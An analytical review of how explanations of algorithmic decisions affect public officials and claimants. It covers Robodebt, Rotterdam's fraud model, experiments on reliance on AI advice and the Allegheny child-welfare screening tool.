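Robodebt's planners treated hundreds of thousands of mismatches between tax and benefit records as a sign of as many debts. The Royal Commission's overview points out that a mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment. Officers' manual reviews had probably already recovered most of the money, because they concentrated on the largest discrepancies. A compliance officer who had worked through a few hundred of these files could have told the planners both things.

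A model learns to predict what its training records contain, which may differ from what the office wants to know. In Rotterdam, the records came from people whom experts had selected for investigation. Buszydlik and colleagues think this probably explains why the model flagged vulnerable groups more often than expected.

For example, two neighbourhoods might each have 1,000 claimants, 50 of whom have broken the rules. In the first, investigators follow up tip-offs, examine 100 people and catch 20. In the second, they choose 100 people at random and catch 5. The true rate is 5% in both places, but a model trained on these 200 files will estimate the rate at 20% in the first neighbourhood and 5% in the second.

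If an explanation then lists a claimant's neighbourhood as the main reason for her high score, it is completely faithful, because the model did use her neighbourhood. The claimant has no way of finding out that the investigators chose people differently in the two places. The investigators know this, and a statistician who learns it from them can check random samples from both.

### Patterns across many cases

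Some errors exist only in the pattern across many cases. De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022), in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, discuss a system that sorted applicants for entry to the UK by how much scrutiny they needed, while officials made the final decisions. Critics feared that it would create a fast lane for white people. An official might be able to justify each decision, and each applicant might accept the explanation, but the difference in treatment would show only when somebody compared the groups. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, raises the same concern about benefits. Telling a person why she was refused may not reveal bias in the data or the influence of a private vendor.

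To notice such a pattern, a person needs access to many cases and some idea of what to look for. A welfare adviser may see several similar clients in a month, while an auditor may have all the records but not know which comparisons to make. In Rotterdam, journalists coordinated by Lighthouse Reports obtained the training data, the model and its code, and found bias against vulnerable groups. One of the profiles they tested, a single mother, combined about five inputs. The inputs can be combined in 49,455 ways even if only two are taken at a time, so somebody who knows the city's claimants has to suggest where to start. The city had developed tools for measuring unequal effects across groups, but the staff who ran the model never actively used them.

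### Five hazards in Rotterdam's fraud model

Buszydlik and colleagues also asked how much difference better explanations could have made. Rotterdam's model was a pilot that launched 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019, and the city withdrew it in 2021. The researchers mapped the staff, procedures and software around the model using a safety engineering method that looks for control actions that are missing, badly timed or unsafe. They identified five hazards this way and considered whether explanations could reduce each one, generously assuming that the explanations were faithful and meaningful.

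| Hazard | What could go wrong | Verdict on explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient data quality | The model uses biased, subjective or irrelevant inputs | Not enough, though they may prompt officials to think about the inputs |
| Erroneous interpretation of outcomes | Staff cannot correct a model they do not understand, and recipients cannot object to its results | Some help, but each method covers only part of the model |
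| Weak transparency standards | The city does not tell people that a model selected them | Not relevant, because this is a matter of procedure |
| Unreliable handling of complaints | People who depend on benefits hesitate to complain, and the model makes complaints harder to argue | Some help, if they show people what they can change and staff assist them |
| Imprecise model feedback | The model keeps selecting people whom investigators have already cleared | No meaningful help, because the city must change the model or the selection process |

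They conclude that explanations could reasonably mitigate only two of the five. Judging by their assessment of each, these are the interpretation of outcomes and the handling of complaints. Even there, the practical problems are considerable. One method for generating counterfactuals proposed changing as many as 70 inputs at once, which is useless as advice to a welfare recipient. An interpretable model would not have solved the problem either, since few people could follow even a simple formula with 315 inputs.

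The figure of two out of five does not measure how many real errors explanations would catch, because the hazards are hypothetical scenarios. Buszydlik and colleagues constructed them from public documents after the city declined an interview, and they acknowledge that other researchers might have drawn up a somewhat different list.

Their verdict on data quality may also be a little harsh. The city's data scientists had ranked the inputs by importance, and the top 50 included several that an outside advisory commission considered unsuitable for profiling. Such a ranking is a kind of explanation, and it showed which inputs to check but not which were unsuitable. The commission had to judge that from its knowledge of welfare and discrimination.

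### Bad explanations and political disagreement

A government could fix every data error in a fraud model and still face protests about using it at all. De Bruijn and colleagues give seven reasons why explanations often fail to win public acceptance:

1. Most people lack the expertise to understand an explanation or judge whether the decision was fair.
2. The experts who write explanations make biased and disputable choices.
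3. Data and algorithms change, so explanations go out of date.
4. Many algorithms and data sources affect one another.
5. Outcomes differ from person to person, so a general explanation may not fit an individual case.
6. Governments often use algorithms on "wicked" problems, where the facts are ambiguous and people disagree about values.
7. A causal account of an output may not match how the algorithm reached it.

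Most of these difficulties concern explanations. A causal account that does not match the algorithm is unfaithful, and a true explanation removes the problem. Changing data and interacting algorithms make a true explanation harder to produce. Lack of expertise and differences between individuals make the explanation less useful to the reader. Only wicked problems mainly involve political disagreement, although politics can also influence the choices experts make when they write explanations.

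Hardly any of the seven items on the list applies to Robodebt. The averaging formula was simple enough to understand without technical training. Nor was this a wicked problem, because the statute specified whose income counted and in which fortnight. Most recipients lacked knowledge of the law. A true, clear explanation of a legally wrong decision does not really fit anywhere on the list.

De Bruijn and colleagues, who are chiefly concerned with trust, argue that when a decision is politically charged and has a large impact, people will find reasons to distrust the explanation however good it is. That may well be true, but an agency could use it as an excuse to dismiss its critics. Robodebt was politically charged and had a large impact, and its critics were right to distrust it.

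In other cases the disagreement really is political. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, combined data from many public agencies and could single out whole neighbourhoods, for example those with low incomes and expensive cars. An experienced fraud investigator may know whether that combination predicts fraud, but her experience does not settle whether the state should treat everyone in the neighbourhood as a suspect. An official can still explain which position in a dispute a program implements, and a parliament can then debate it, so De Bruijn and colleagues go too far when they claim that it is impossible by definition to explain something ambiguous. They also propose improving the decisions themselves, for example by having professionals decide cases in parallel with the algorithm.

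### What explanations can expose

Robodebt may make explanations seem less useful than they are, because the government never really explained the scheme to the people it affected. If the letter to the woman with 13 fortnights of work had listed the income that the department assumed for each fortnight, she would have seen 1,000 dollars next to weeks when she had no job. She would have known without a lawyer's help that this was false.

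Instead, the website showed people an employer's name and a total for a period, and asked them to confirm it. Some confirmed it because the total was correct for the year. According to the Royal Commission's overview, nobody warned them that the department would average the figure and use it to raise a debt. By the end of 2016, outsiders had worked out what was happening and were publicly criticising the averaging as inaccurate and possibly unlawful. This would surely have been harder if the formula had been a neural network.

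Even a perfect letter helps only people who read it. In the 2015 pilots, about 40% of recipients made contact. Others had moved house, did not understand what they had to do, or thought their dealings with the benefits office had ended long ago. When people did not respond, the program averaged their income by default.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decision-making in plain language on their websites. It also recommended that they open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems, and that managers consult frontline staff properly when they design new programs.

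Software that compares explanations with the statute might do some of the legal checking. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) tested such a program on 50 appeal cases from CalFresh, California's food assistance scheme. A language model translated the state's eligibility manual into logical rules, then did the same for the agency's stated reason. A solver, a program that looks for contradictions, checked whether the reason, the facts and the outcome were consistent with the rules.

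In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41, which was above the $2,082 limit the researchers used. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but left the reason as it was, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the rule on gross income.

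They reversed the outcome in each of the 50 cases in the same way. The program classified about 98% of the original and reversed versions correctly but was less reliable at identifying the relevant rules. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its scores on this task ranged from 0.51 for cases about income to 0.83 for cases about citizenship.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easy. Any clerk would notice the contradiction in approving someone because he earns too much, and the study did not include subtler mistakes such as a missing exception. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla caution that a contradiction shows only that the stated reason does not justify the outcome, which may still be correct. Finding no contradiction also does not show that the facts are right. San Diego County had estimated the man's wages by assuming that he would work 14 hours a week. If he had worked fewer, the solver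 would have accepted the wrong total, because it had no other figure to compare it with.

Someone also has to check that the rules are right. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla suggest that agency reviewers or the state comptroller could adjust the tool when eligibility criteria change, and acknowledge that logical rules cannot fully capture discretion and contextual exceptions. Even the San Diego case involved two income limits for a single person, $1,354 and $2,082, depending on the type of eligibility. The man's income was above both, but the result for someone earning $1,800 would depend on which limit the program applied, and a person who knows CalFresh would have to check that it was the right one.

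Robodebt would have been a much harder test. If the department had entered 1,000 dollars as the woman's income for each fortnight, the solver would have found her debt consistent with the law. It could have detected the error only if the figure was identified as an average in the input and the encoded rules required actual income. Human Services or Social Services would probably have supplied those rules. In 2017 the Ombudsman received legal advice about the scheme. The Royal Commission later found that this advice was incorrect and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. A solver that relied on rules written under the same pressure could have approved every debt.

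## Experiments on officials who are shown explanations

Researchers test how well people catch an AI system's mistakes by giving them advice that is wrong in a known share of cases and adding explanations for some of them. Many of these experiments use students or online volunteers because enough officials are hard to recruit, so there is less evidence about officials than one might expect from the number of studies.

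### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

People advised by an AI can err by following wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Counting how often people agree with the AI does not measure this ability, because someone who always agrees with an accurate system will make mostly correct decisions without checking anything.

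Researchers therefore need two rates. Let F be the share of right advice that people follow and R the share of wrong advice that they reject. If the AI is right with probability p and there are only two options, the share of correct decisions is

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,F+(1-p)\,R$$

When the AI is usually right, people's accuracy depends much more on how often they follow correct advice than on how often they reject wrong advice. An explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often will therefore raise their accuracy, even if they catch fewer errors.

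In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured both rates. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or assessed used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an AI verdict that was right 75% of the time. Three car experts had decided the correct answers without seeing the AI's advice. One group saw only the overall verdict. The other groups also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both.

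| | Overall verdict only | Explanations and separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions (AI right 75% of the time) | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Correct decisions if the AI were right 50% of the time | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Correct decisions if the AI were right 25% of the time | 49.8% | 45.9% |

The last two rows apply the same rates to a less accurate AI. The benefit of the fuller display almost disappears when the AI is right half the time, and turns into a loss when it is usually wrong. Participants would also have been right more often, in 75% of cases, if they had always agreed with the real AI.

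The four groups did not differ significantly in how they handled wrong advice, so the experiment does not prove that the fuller display made people worse at spotting errors, but there is also no sign that it made them better. Explanations alone raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

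The separate verdicts did clearer harm, reducing the rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants apparently took agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was no more accurate when the verdicts agreed. A housing officer could similarly treat income and working hours as independent evidence against a claimant, even though both figures may come from the same payslip.

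Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. Following wrong advice is not always a sign of this bias, because the person might have made the same mistake without the advice. Some experiments therefore record people's answers before showing them the advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who started with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one about a third of the time, and people who started with a wrong answer ignored the AI's right one about half the time. The same group can therefore trust a system too much in some cases and too little in others.

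### Thirty immigration cases

Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, studied decisions much closer to those of a public office. They wrote 30 applications for asylum or a residence permit, based on the procedures of the Dutch immigration service. Each included details such as the applicant's country of origin, profession, income and reasons for coming. The researchers used only cases in which the correct decision was undisputed, and gave participants the relevant legislation. Participants had to grant or refuse each application and received no feedback.

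Participants decided either without help or with one of two aids. One was a machine-learning system that suggested a decision and displayed a level of certainty. The other was a rule-based system that suggested a decision and let participants look at the rules and data behind it. Half of the suggestions from each aid were wrong. The researchers had entered some incorrect data, left some exceptions out of the rules and included rules that did not suit the context.

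The table gives the average number of correct decisions out of 30.

| | No aid | Machine learning | Readable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced participants | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experienced participants | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| Advantage of experience | 4.00 | 3.04 | 2.94 |

Janssen and colleagues conclude that explainable AI combined with experience helps people detect wrong suggestions. Their data show two separate effects. Experienced participants did better with or without an aid, and both groups did best with readable rules. If explanations helped experts most, which would be an important result for a public office, experience should have made the biggest difference when people could read the rules. It made the smallest difference there, and the three gaps between the groups do not differ significantly (p = 0.868). If the true gaps were equal, chance would produce differences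 at least this large about 87% of the time.

The study also uses "experienced" in an unusual sense. The researchers could not recruit enough immigration service staff, so most participants were master's students preparing for government work. They classed international students as experienced because they had applied for a Dutch visa, although these students knew the process as applicants rather than as officers who decide claims. A few civil servants took part and their results looked similar, but there were too few of them for a statistical comparison.

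It is also unclear how much of the benefit of readable rules came from the explanation. The two aids used different algorithms, and one aid's 15 wrong suggestions may have been easier to spot than the other's. To isolate the explanation's effect, the researchers would have had to present the same suggestions with and without the rules.

The totals do not separate the two rates either. With readable rules, the average for all participants was 25.80, so they rejected between 10.80 and 15 of the 15 wrong suggestions, depending on how many of the 15 right ones they followed. With machine learning, the average was 24.65 and the range is 9.65 to 15. Because these ranges overlap, either aid could have been better for detecting errors.

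Still, the lower ends of the ranges are encouraging. On average, participants must have rejected at least 64% of the wrong suggestions from machine learning and 72% of those from the rules, compared with about 40% in the used-car experiment. It probably helped that they had clear cases and the law in front of them. The number of wrong suggestions may also have helped, if it made them suspicious.

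The gain over deciding alone is odd, though, because in a choice between two options, suggestions that are right half the time are no better than a coin toss unless the person can tell which ones are right. The benefit may have come from the certainty figures or from the rules participants could consult. It may also reflect differences between the people in each condition, since it is unclear from the article whether the same people took part in all three conditions.

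### Police officers and their own judgment

In Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen's experiment, *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), 124 Dutch street-level police officers each responded to up to three invented crimes (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing), giving 294 responses. For each crime, the officer chose between two locations for intercepting the suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one of them.

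The researchers randomly varied whether the recommended location matched or went against what police officers would normally think, and whether the recommendation came with an explanation. For the robbery, interviews had shown that officers expect suspects to escape by car along the motorway, so the matching recommendation was a location near the motorway, with the explanation that robbers often flee that way.

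Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. When the recommendation matched professional judgment, trust averaged 5.26 without an explanation and 5.25 with one. When it did not, the averages were 4.73 and 4.98. Matching professional judgment had a significant effect on trust (p = 0.003), but the explanation did not (p = 0.328). Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

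Selten and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that even a well-explained system will not overturn professional intuition. They estimate that explanations raised trust by 0.13 points, but the margin of error includes increases of up to 0.40, about as large as the effect of matching the officers' judgment. The explanations were also short and, at least in the robbery case, repeated something officers already knew. An explanation with new information, such as a sighting of the car, might have changed more minds.

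The experiment cannot show whether the officers were right to trust their own judgment, because neither location was the correct answer. Selten and colleagues argue that officers who weigh advice against their experience can correct a faulty system, but will not correct an error that agrees with their own prejudice. A fair system may not correct that prejudice either.

Madalina Busuioc and the political scientist Saar Alon-Barkat use the term "selective adherence" for the tendency to follow advice when it fits one's prior view. In experiments published in 2023, they gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The two groups were about equally likely to follow it, so there was no evidence of automation bias, meaning extra deference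 to a machine. Participants might still have deferred too much to both sources.

The researchers then varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The repeat took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used to check childcare benefits, and they suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

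Given these results, whether an official accepts a system's error may depend more on what the official already believes than on obedience. An officer who knows from experience that hospitals sometimes pay late may question the cleaner's March income, while one whose experience suggests that cleaners often understate their earnings may find the refusal convincing.

Survey experiments are also limited because they last only minutes and involve a system that participants have never used. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, such as aviation. An officer who has seen a system get hundreds of claims right may check the next one less carefully than a volunteer who has just started using it. Field studies of child-protection staff come closer to everyday work.

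### Persuasion without better checking

An explanation can increase trust even when the reader learns nothing from it. *Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) describes a study in which people watched three robots cross a field of boulders and lava. The robots took identical actions but explained them differently, and one only recited unlabelled numbers from its internal calculations. Participants with a background in AI admitted that they did not fully understand the numbers but thought this robot more intelligent. Participants without that background took the obscurity of the numbers as a sign of intelligence. The researchers had included the robot only as a baseline and did not expect either reaction. A housing officer could easily react the same way to a list of SHAP values.

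In the 2026 article *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for the psychological mechanism. They asked 200 online volunteers to judge whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was wrong half the time because the researchers had tampered with some of its input data. About half of the participants also saw SHAP explanations.

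Across twelve tasks, participants made an average of 1.0 harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one, and 0.6 helpful switches. Those who thought the AI was transparent tended to consider it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. But among people with similar trust in the AI and similar views on its responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people scrutinise the advice but also make them more willing to leave the decision to the AI.

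This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but participants themselves rated how much they trusted the AI and how transparent it seemed. Someone who likes computers might rate an AI as both clear and competent, whatever it displays. The correlation between receiving an explanation and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could well be chance in a group of 200.

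People's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to the explanations' effects. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations and spent more time looking at the part of the screen that showed them. But the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the AI's suggestions or how confident they felt.

A fact-checking experiment gave similar results. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes its design. Participants saw a claim, the AI's verdict and how certain the AI was, and some also received an explanation of the verdict or of the uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) appears to report the experiment's results. Participants found both kinds of explanation useful, but neither kind affected their trust or confidence. They also reported using the explanations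 less often when the AI was wrong (48.1%) than when it was right (55.5%).

### Results across many experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the results of many such experiments. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no support, but only slightly better than people given the advice alone. Studies at greater risk of bias reported larger gains. An agency that compares staff using a new system that explains its advice with staff working alone could therefore credit the explanations with an improvement that came mostly from the advice.

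Haag also found that the type of explanation made no significant difference on average. A list of factors might still be decisive in one task and useless in another, and an average over many tasks would hide this.

Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments with even less favourable results: on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This standard is demanding because a team can beat the unaided person and still do worse than the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the pessimistic reading and argues that the research has paid too little attention to whether people can learn. Neither Janssen and colleagues nor Matschak and colleagues told participants during the experiment whether they had decided correctly, so participants could not find out when the AI tended to fail.

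Results from experiments without feedback may still apply to a benefits office, because a housing officer usually finds out that a refusal was wrong only if the claimant challenges it. If the cleaner does not appeal, the refusal looks correct, and the officer has no reason to doubt the next one like it.

### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

*Engaging with AI* (2025) summarises research finding that people often weigh the effort of checking advice against the likely benefit, and accept the advice if checking seems too much trouble. Suppose a system is wrong in one claim out of 20 and a proper check takes 20 minutes. An officer who checks every claim spends 400 minutes for each error she finds. If an explanation cuts the check to one minute without making it less reliable, she spends 20 minutes per error, which a busy office might accept.

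This is why Fok and Weld judge explanations by whether they help a person verify the answer. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to check a claim for themselves predicted their reliance better than the presence of an explanation did. The need to verify may also explain why explanations helped participants in the used-car experiment so little when the advice was wrong. An explanation could mention high mileage or a scratched door, but participants would still have had to know how much these lower the price.

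Some of the best evidence that explanations can help comes from tasks where people inspect images. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested factory workers who inspected electronic products for defects and radiologists who looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Both groups did better when the AI highlighted the suspicious part of the image than when it gave only its verdict. With the highlighting, an inspector knows where to look and can judge for herself whether there is a defect. The participants were experts, so the result does not suggest that an untrained person could do the same.

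Text can work similarly if the evidence is at hand. One participant in the fact-checking experiment reported, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Participants found such errors by comparing the explanation with the source material. The housing office could likewise list each of the cleaner's wage payments with the months she earned and received it, next to the rule on late wages. Even a new officer could then find the mistake in about a minute, if somebody who knew the rule had designed the display.

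Explanations can also expose a factor that should not affect the decision. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions in a parole experiment. The researchers simulated the recommendations and explanations to control the bias. They caution that the results may not carry over to real systems.

In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of who would fail to repay. Participants were more likely to override the AI's recommendation when explanations revealed that it had marked down women or non-White borrowers. The recommendation was the most profitable one, so they were objecting to its grounds rather than correcting a bad forecast. They did not need to know anything about lending to make that objection.

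But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations appeared purely financial or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden. Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance. A benefits office that rewards its staff for savings or speed could give them a similar reason to avoid explanations.

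## What experienced staff catch, and where they fail

Participants in most of these experiments had only the material the researchers gave them, but an official at work can open an old file, phone a school or ask a colleague. Some of the best evidence on how officials use these other sources comes from child-protection hotlines in the United States, where staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 states had considered using predictive models in child welfare.

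Researchers have focused most on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced in August 2016. When someone reports a family, a call screener records the details, looks the family up in the county's databases and then runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. In the first version, one model predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years if the county investigated, and another predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if it did not. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the family, with no explanation of how the tool had produced it. A foster care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which only a supervisor could cancel.

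### What the score leaves out

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, observed and interviewed 13 of the county's screeners and supervisors. In one case, a judge had told the agency to investigate a family after their child's hearing in juvenile court. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The caseworker still wanted to close the case, because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have served no purpose. The score may have summarized the family's history fairly, but it did not account for the child being in custody.

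Caseworkers also know where the records come from. A family with private insurance can see a private therapist without appearing in the county's databases, while a poorer family's visits to a public clinic are all recorded there. Six caseworkers and three supervisors thought that the tool scored families with long records too high and families with short ones too low. The county's documentation partly contradicts this, because for 45% of families, receiving benefits went with a lower score. One supervisor replied that families on benefits may also have more records of other kinds, which could raise the score.

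Another report concerned a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and seven fillings. His dentist had spent five years trying to get him to come in but had not reported the family. The caseworker believed this was because the boy was white, though the caseworker may have been wrong about the dentist's motives. If a tool gave such a family a low score, a faithful explanation might list "no earlier reports" as the reason, and only someone who knows how reports come about would wonder why there were none.

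Caseworkers sometimes act on a combination of factors. In one case, a friend had reported a single mother of four for using drugs and neglecting her children, and the score was 11, which the caseworker considered low. The caseworker still recommended an investigation because the report combined drugs, young children, a recent truancy case and bad teeth, and said that one or two of these would not have been enough. Such tacit knowledge is hard to write into a rule and hard for anyone else to check.

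Local facts can suggest both lower and higher risk in the same case. A blog post about the study by the research lab GroupLens (2022) describes a couple whose relative had reported a filthy house, cocaine and an unsupervised one-year-old. A visitor from the agency found a clean house and the mother at home, a year sober, but the father said he was using drugs again.

### When the tool showed the wrong score

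In the tool's first years, a technical fault let researchers see whether staff notice errors. Some database queries returned zero for families that did have a relevant history, so the scores the tool showed were often too low and sometimes too high. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records themselves.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Staff chose not to investigate 34% of the referrals that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 43% of those it flagged by mistake. The difference between mistaken and correct flags must be somewhat larger, because the 34% includes the mistaken ones.

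That still leaves more than half of the wrong flags in place. Not all of these were staff mistakes, since a family can deserve an investigation without scoring 18, and the county investigated about 45% of the referrals where staff had a choice.

Screeners did better when the score they saw was too low. Among referrals that showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. The investigators, who worked in other offices and did not see the scores, then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% of those in the second. So the screeners had picked out families that other professionals also thought needed help.

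The main limit of this study is that it measures staff against the score the tool would have given with correct data, which may itself be a poor guide to a child's safety. It does show that people with access to the original records can make up for data that a program has lost. A housing officer who could see only the cleaner's score could not do this.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also considered whether an explanation would have helped. If the tool had displayed the values it used, a screener might have noticed a zero for a family with a thick file. But staff might also have trusted the displayed values, stopped opening the files, and missed more errors.

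### Whether experience made the difference

The screeners in that study had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether newer staff would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 76 screeners in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022). Eleven were senior, meaning they had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and 300 after. Sixteen were junior staff who had started later, and 49 were temporary.

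All three groups were more likely to investigate when a score was too low than when it was correct, by 13.8 percentage points for senior staff, 14.8 for junior staff and 14.0 for temporary staff. The differences between the groups are well within what chance would produce. None of the groups made a significant correction for scores that were too high, at least among referrals without a mandatory flag. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly.

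Senior staff followed the score less closely than junior staff. Each extra point was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of about 0.8 percentage points for senior staff and 1.1 for junior staff. Between otherwise identical referrals with scores of 1 and 20, the chance would differ by about 15 percentage points for senior staff and 21 for junior staff.

This makes it harder to base the case for expertise on years of service, but there are reasons for caution. The junior screeners shared a room with senior colleagues, often discussed cases with them, and had supervisors who made the final decisions, so they may have drawn on their colleagues' experience. An office made up entirely of newcomers could do worse. Cheng and Chouldechova also had no good measure of whether children were maltreated, so they could study how people made decisions but not how good those decisions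 were.

### Racial disparities with and without staff

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues asked what would have happened if the tool's score alone had determined the decisions, with every child who scored 15 or more being investigated. They first found that the gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 under the staff's actual decisions. The county then sent them better data, which they used to recalculate the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the percentage of children in each group who faced, or would have faced, an investigation.

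| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, original data | 71.0 | 51.0 | 20.0 |
| Staff with the tool, original data | 61.8 | 52.8 | 9.0 |
| Tool alone, corrected data | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool, corrected data | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool, corrected data | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |

The main result held after the correction, but the comparison of the tool's accuracy with the staff's did not. In the original data, the tool alone was more accurate than the staff (51.0% against 46.5%) at predicting which children would enter foster care or be the subject of another report. In the corrected data, the staff were slightly more accurate (50.4% against 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

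The correction also slightly weakens the comparison of gaps. The researchers chose a cut-off of 15 partly because the tool would have investigated about as many children as the staff did. In the corrected data, it would have investigated about 59% of the Black and white children, while the staff investigated 47%, so some of the difference between the gaps may come from the tool's looser cut-off. But in the original data, the tool's gap was larger than the staff's at every cut-off of 10 or higher.

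The interviews suggest how staff narrowed the gap. Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, and screeners discounted scores that they thought reflected this contact. Five caseworkers also took into account racial bias in who gets reported. But a supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome", and the interviews took place at least three years after the decisions.

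Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compare staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child. Among children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment, the gap was still 8.8 to 10.5 points. The tool reduced the overall gap in investigations by 3.3 points, and the gap in how often children were taken from their homes by 1.7 points, or almost half.

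Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool, but their method is sound enough to take seriously. They found a reduction of 3.3 points, compared with 0.7 points in the corrected data above. The difference may be because they counted referrals instead of children and covered a longer period with later versions of the tool.

Both teams can be right. Staff using the tool treated Black and white families more alike than the tool alone would have, and probably more alike than staff had without it.

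### How experts err

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue for keeping people involved, but they also cite decades of research in which statistical models predicted outcomes better than experts did. Experts are inconsistent as well. Cheng and Chouldechova estimate that a junior screener was about 6 percentage points less likely than a senior one to investigate a referral with the same recorded characteristics and a typical score of 13. Supervisors may have given senior staff harder cases, but if they didn't, a family's chance of being investigated depended partly on which screener handled the referral.

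People do not always use their discretion to make decisions fairer. Cheng and Chouldechova cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges could override recommendations for lenient conditions for moderate-risk defendants. Judges overrode these recommendations more often when the defendant was Black.

Field experiments suggest that experts also do worse without a model's help. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomized child-protection workers' access to a risk score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when workers had the score, perhaps because it let them concentrate on other details of the allegations. Access to the score also reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

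Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual records arranged more services and foster care, mainly for the children at highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no sign that racial disparities grew. Children in foster care may be less likely to appear in new reports about their homes, so the fall may overstate the benefit.

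These trials are good evidence that experts decide better with a model than without one. In both trials, people made the final decision and could read the whole file, so neither tested a model that decides on its own.

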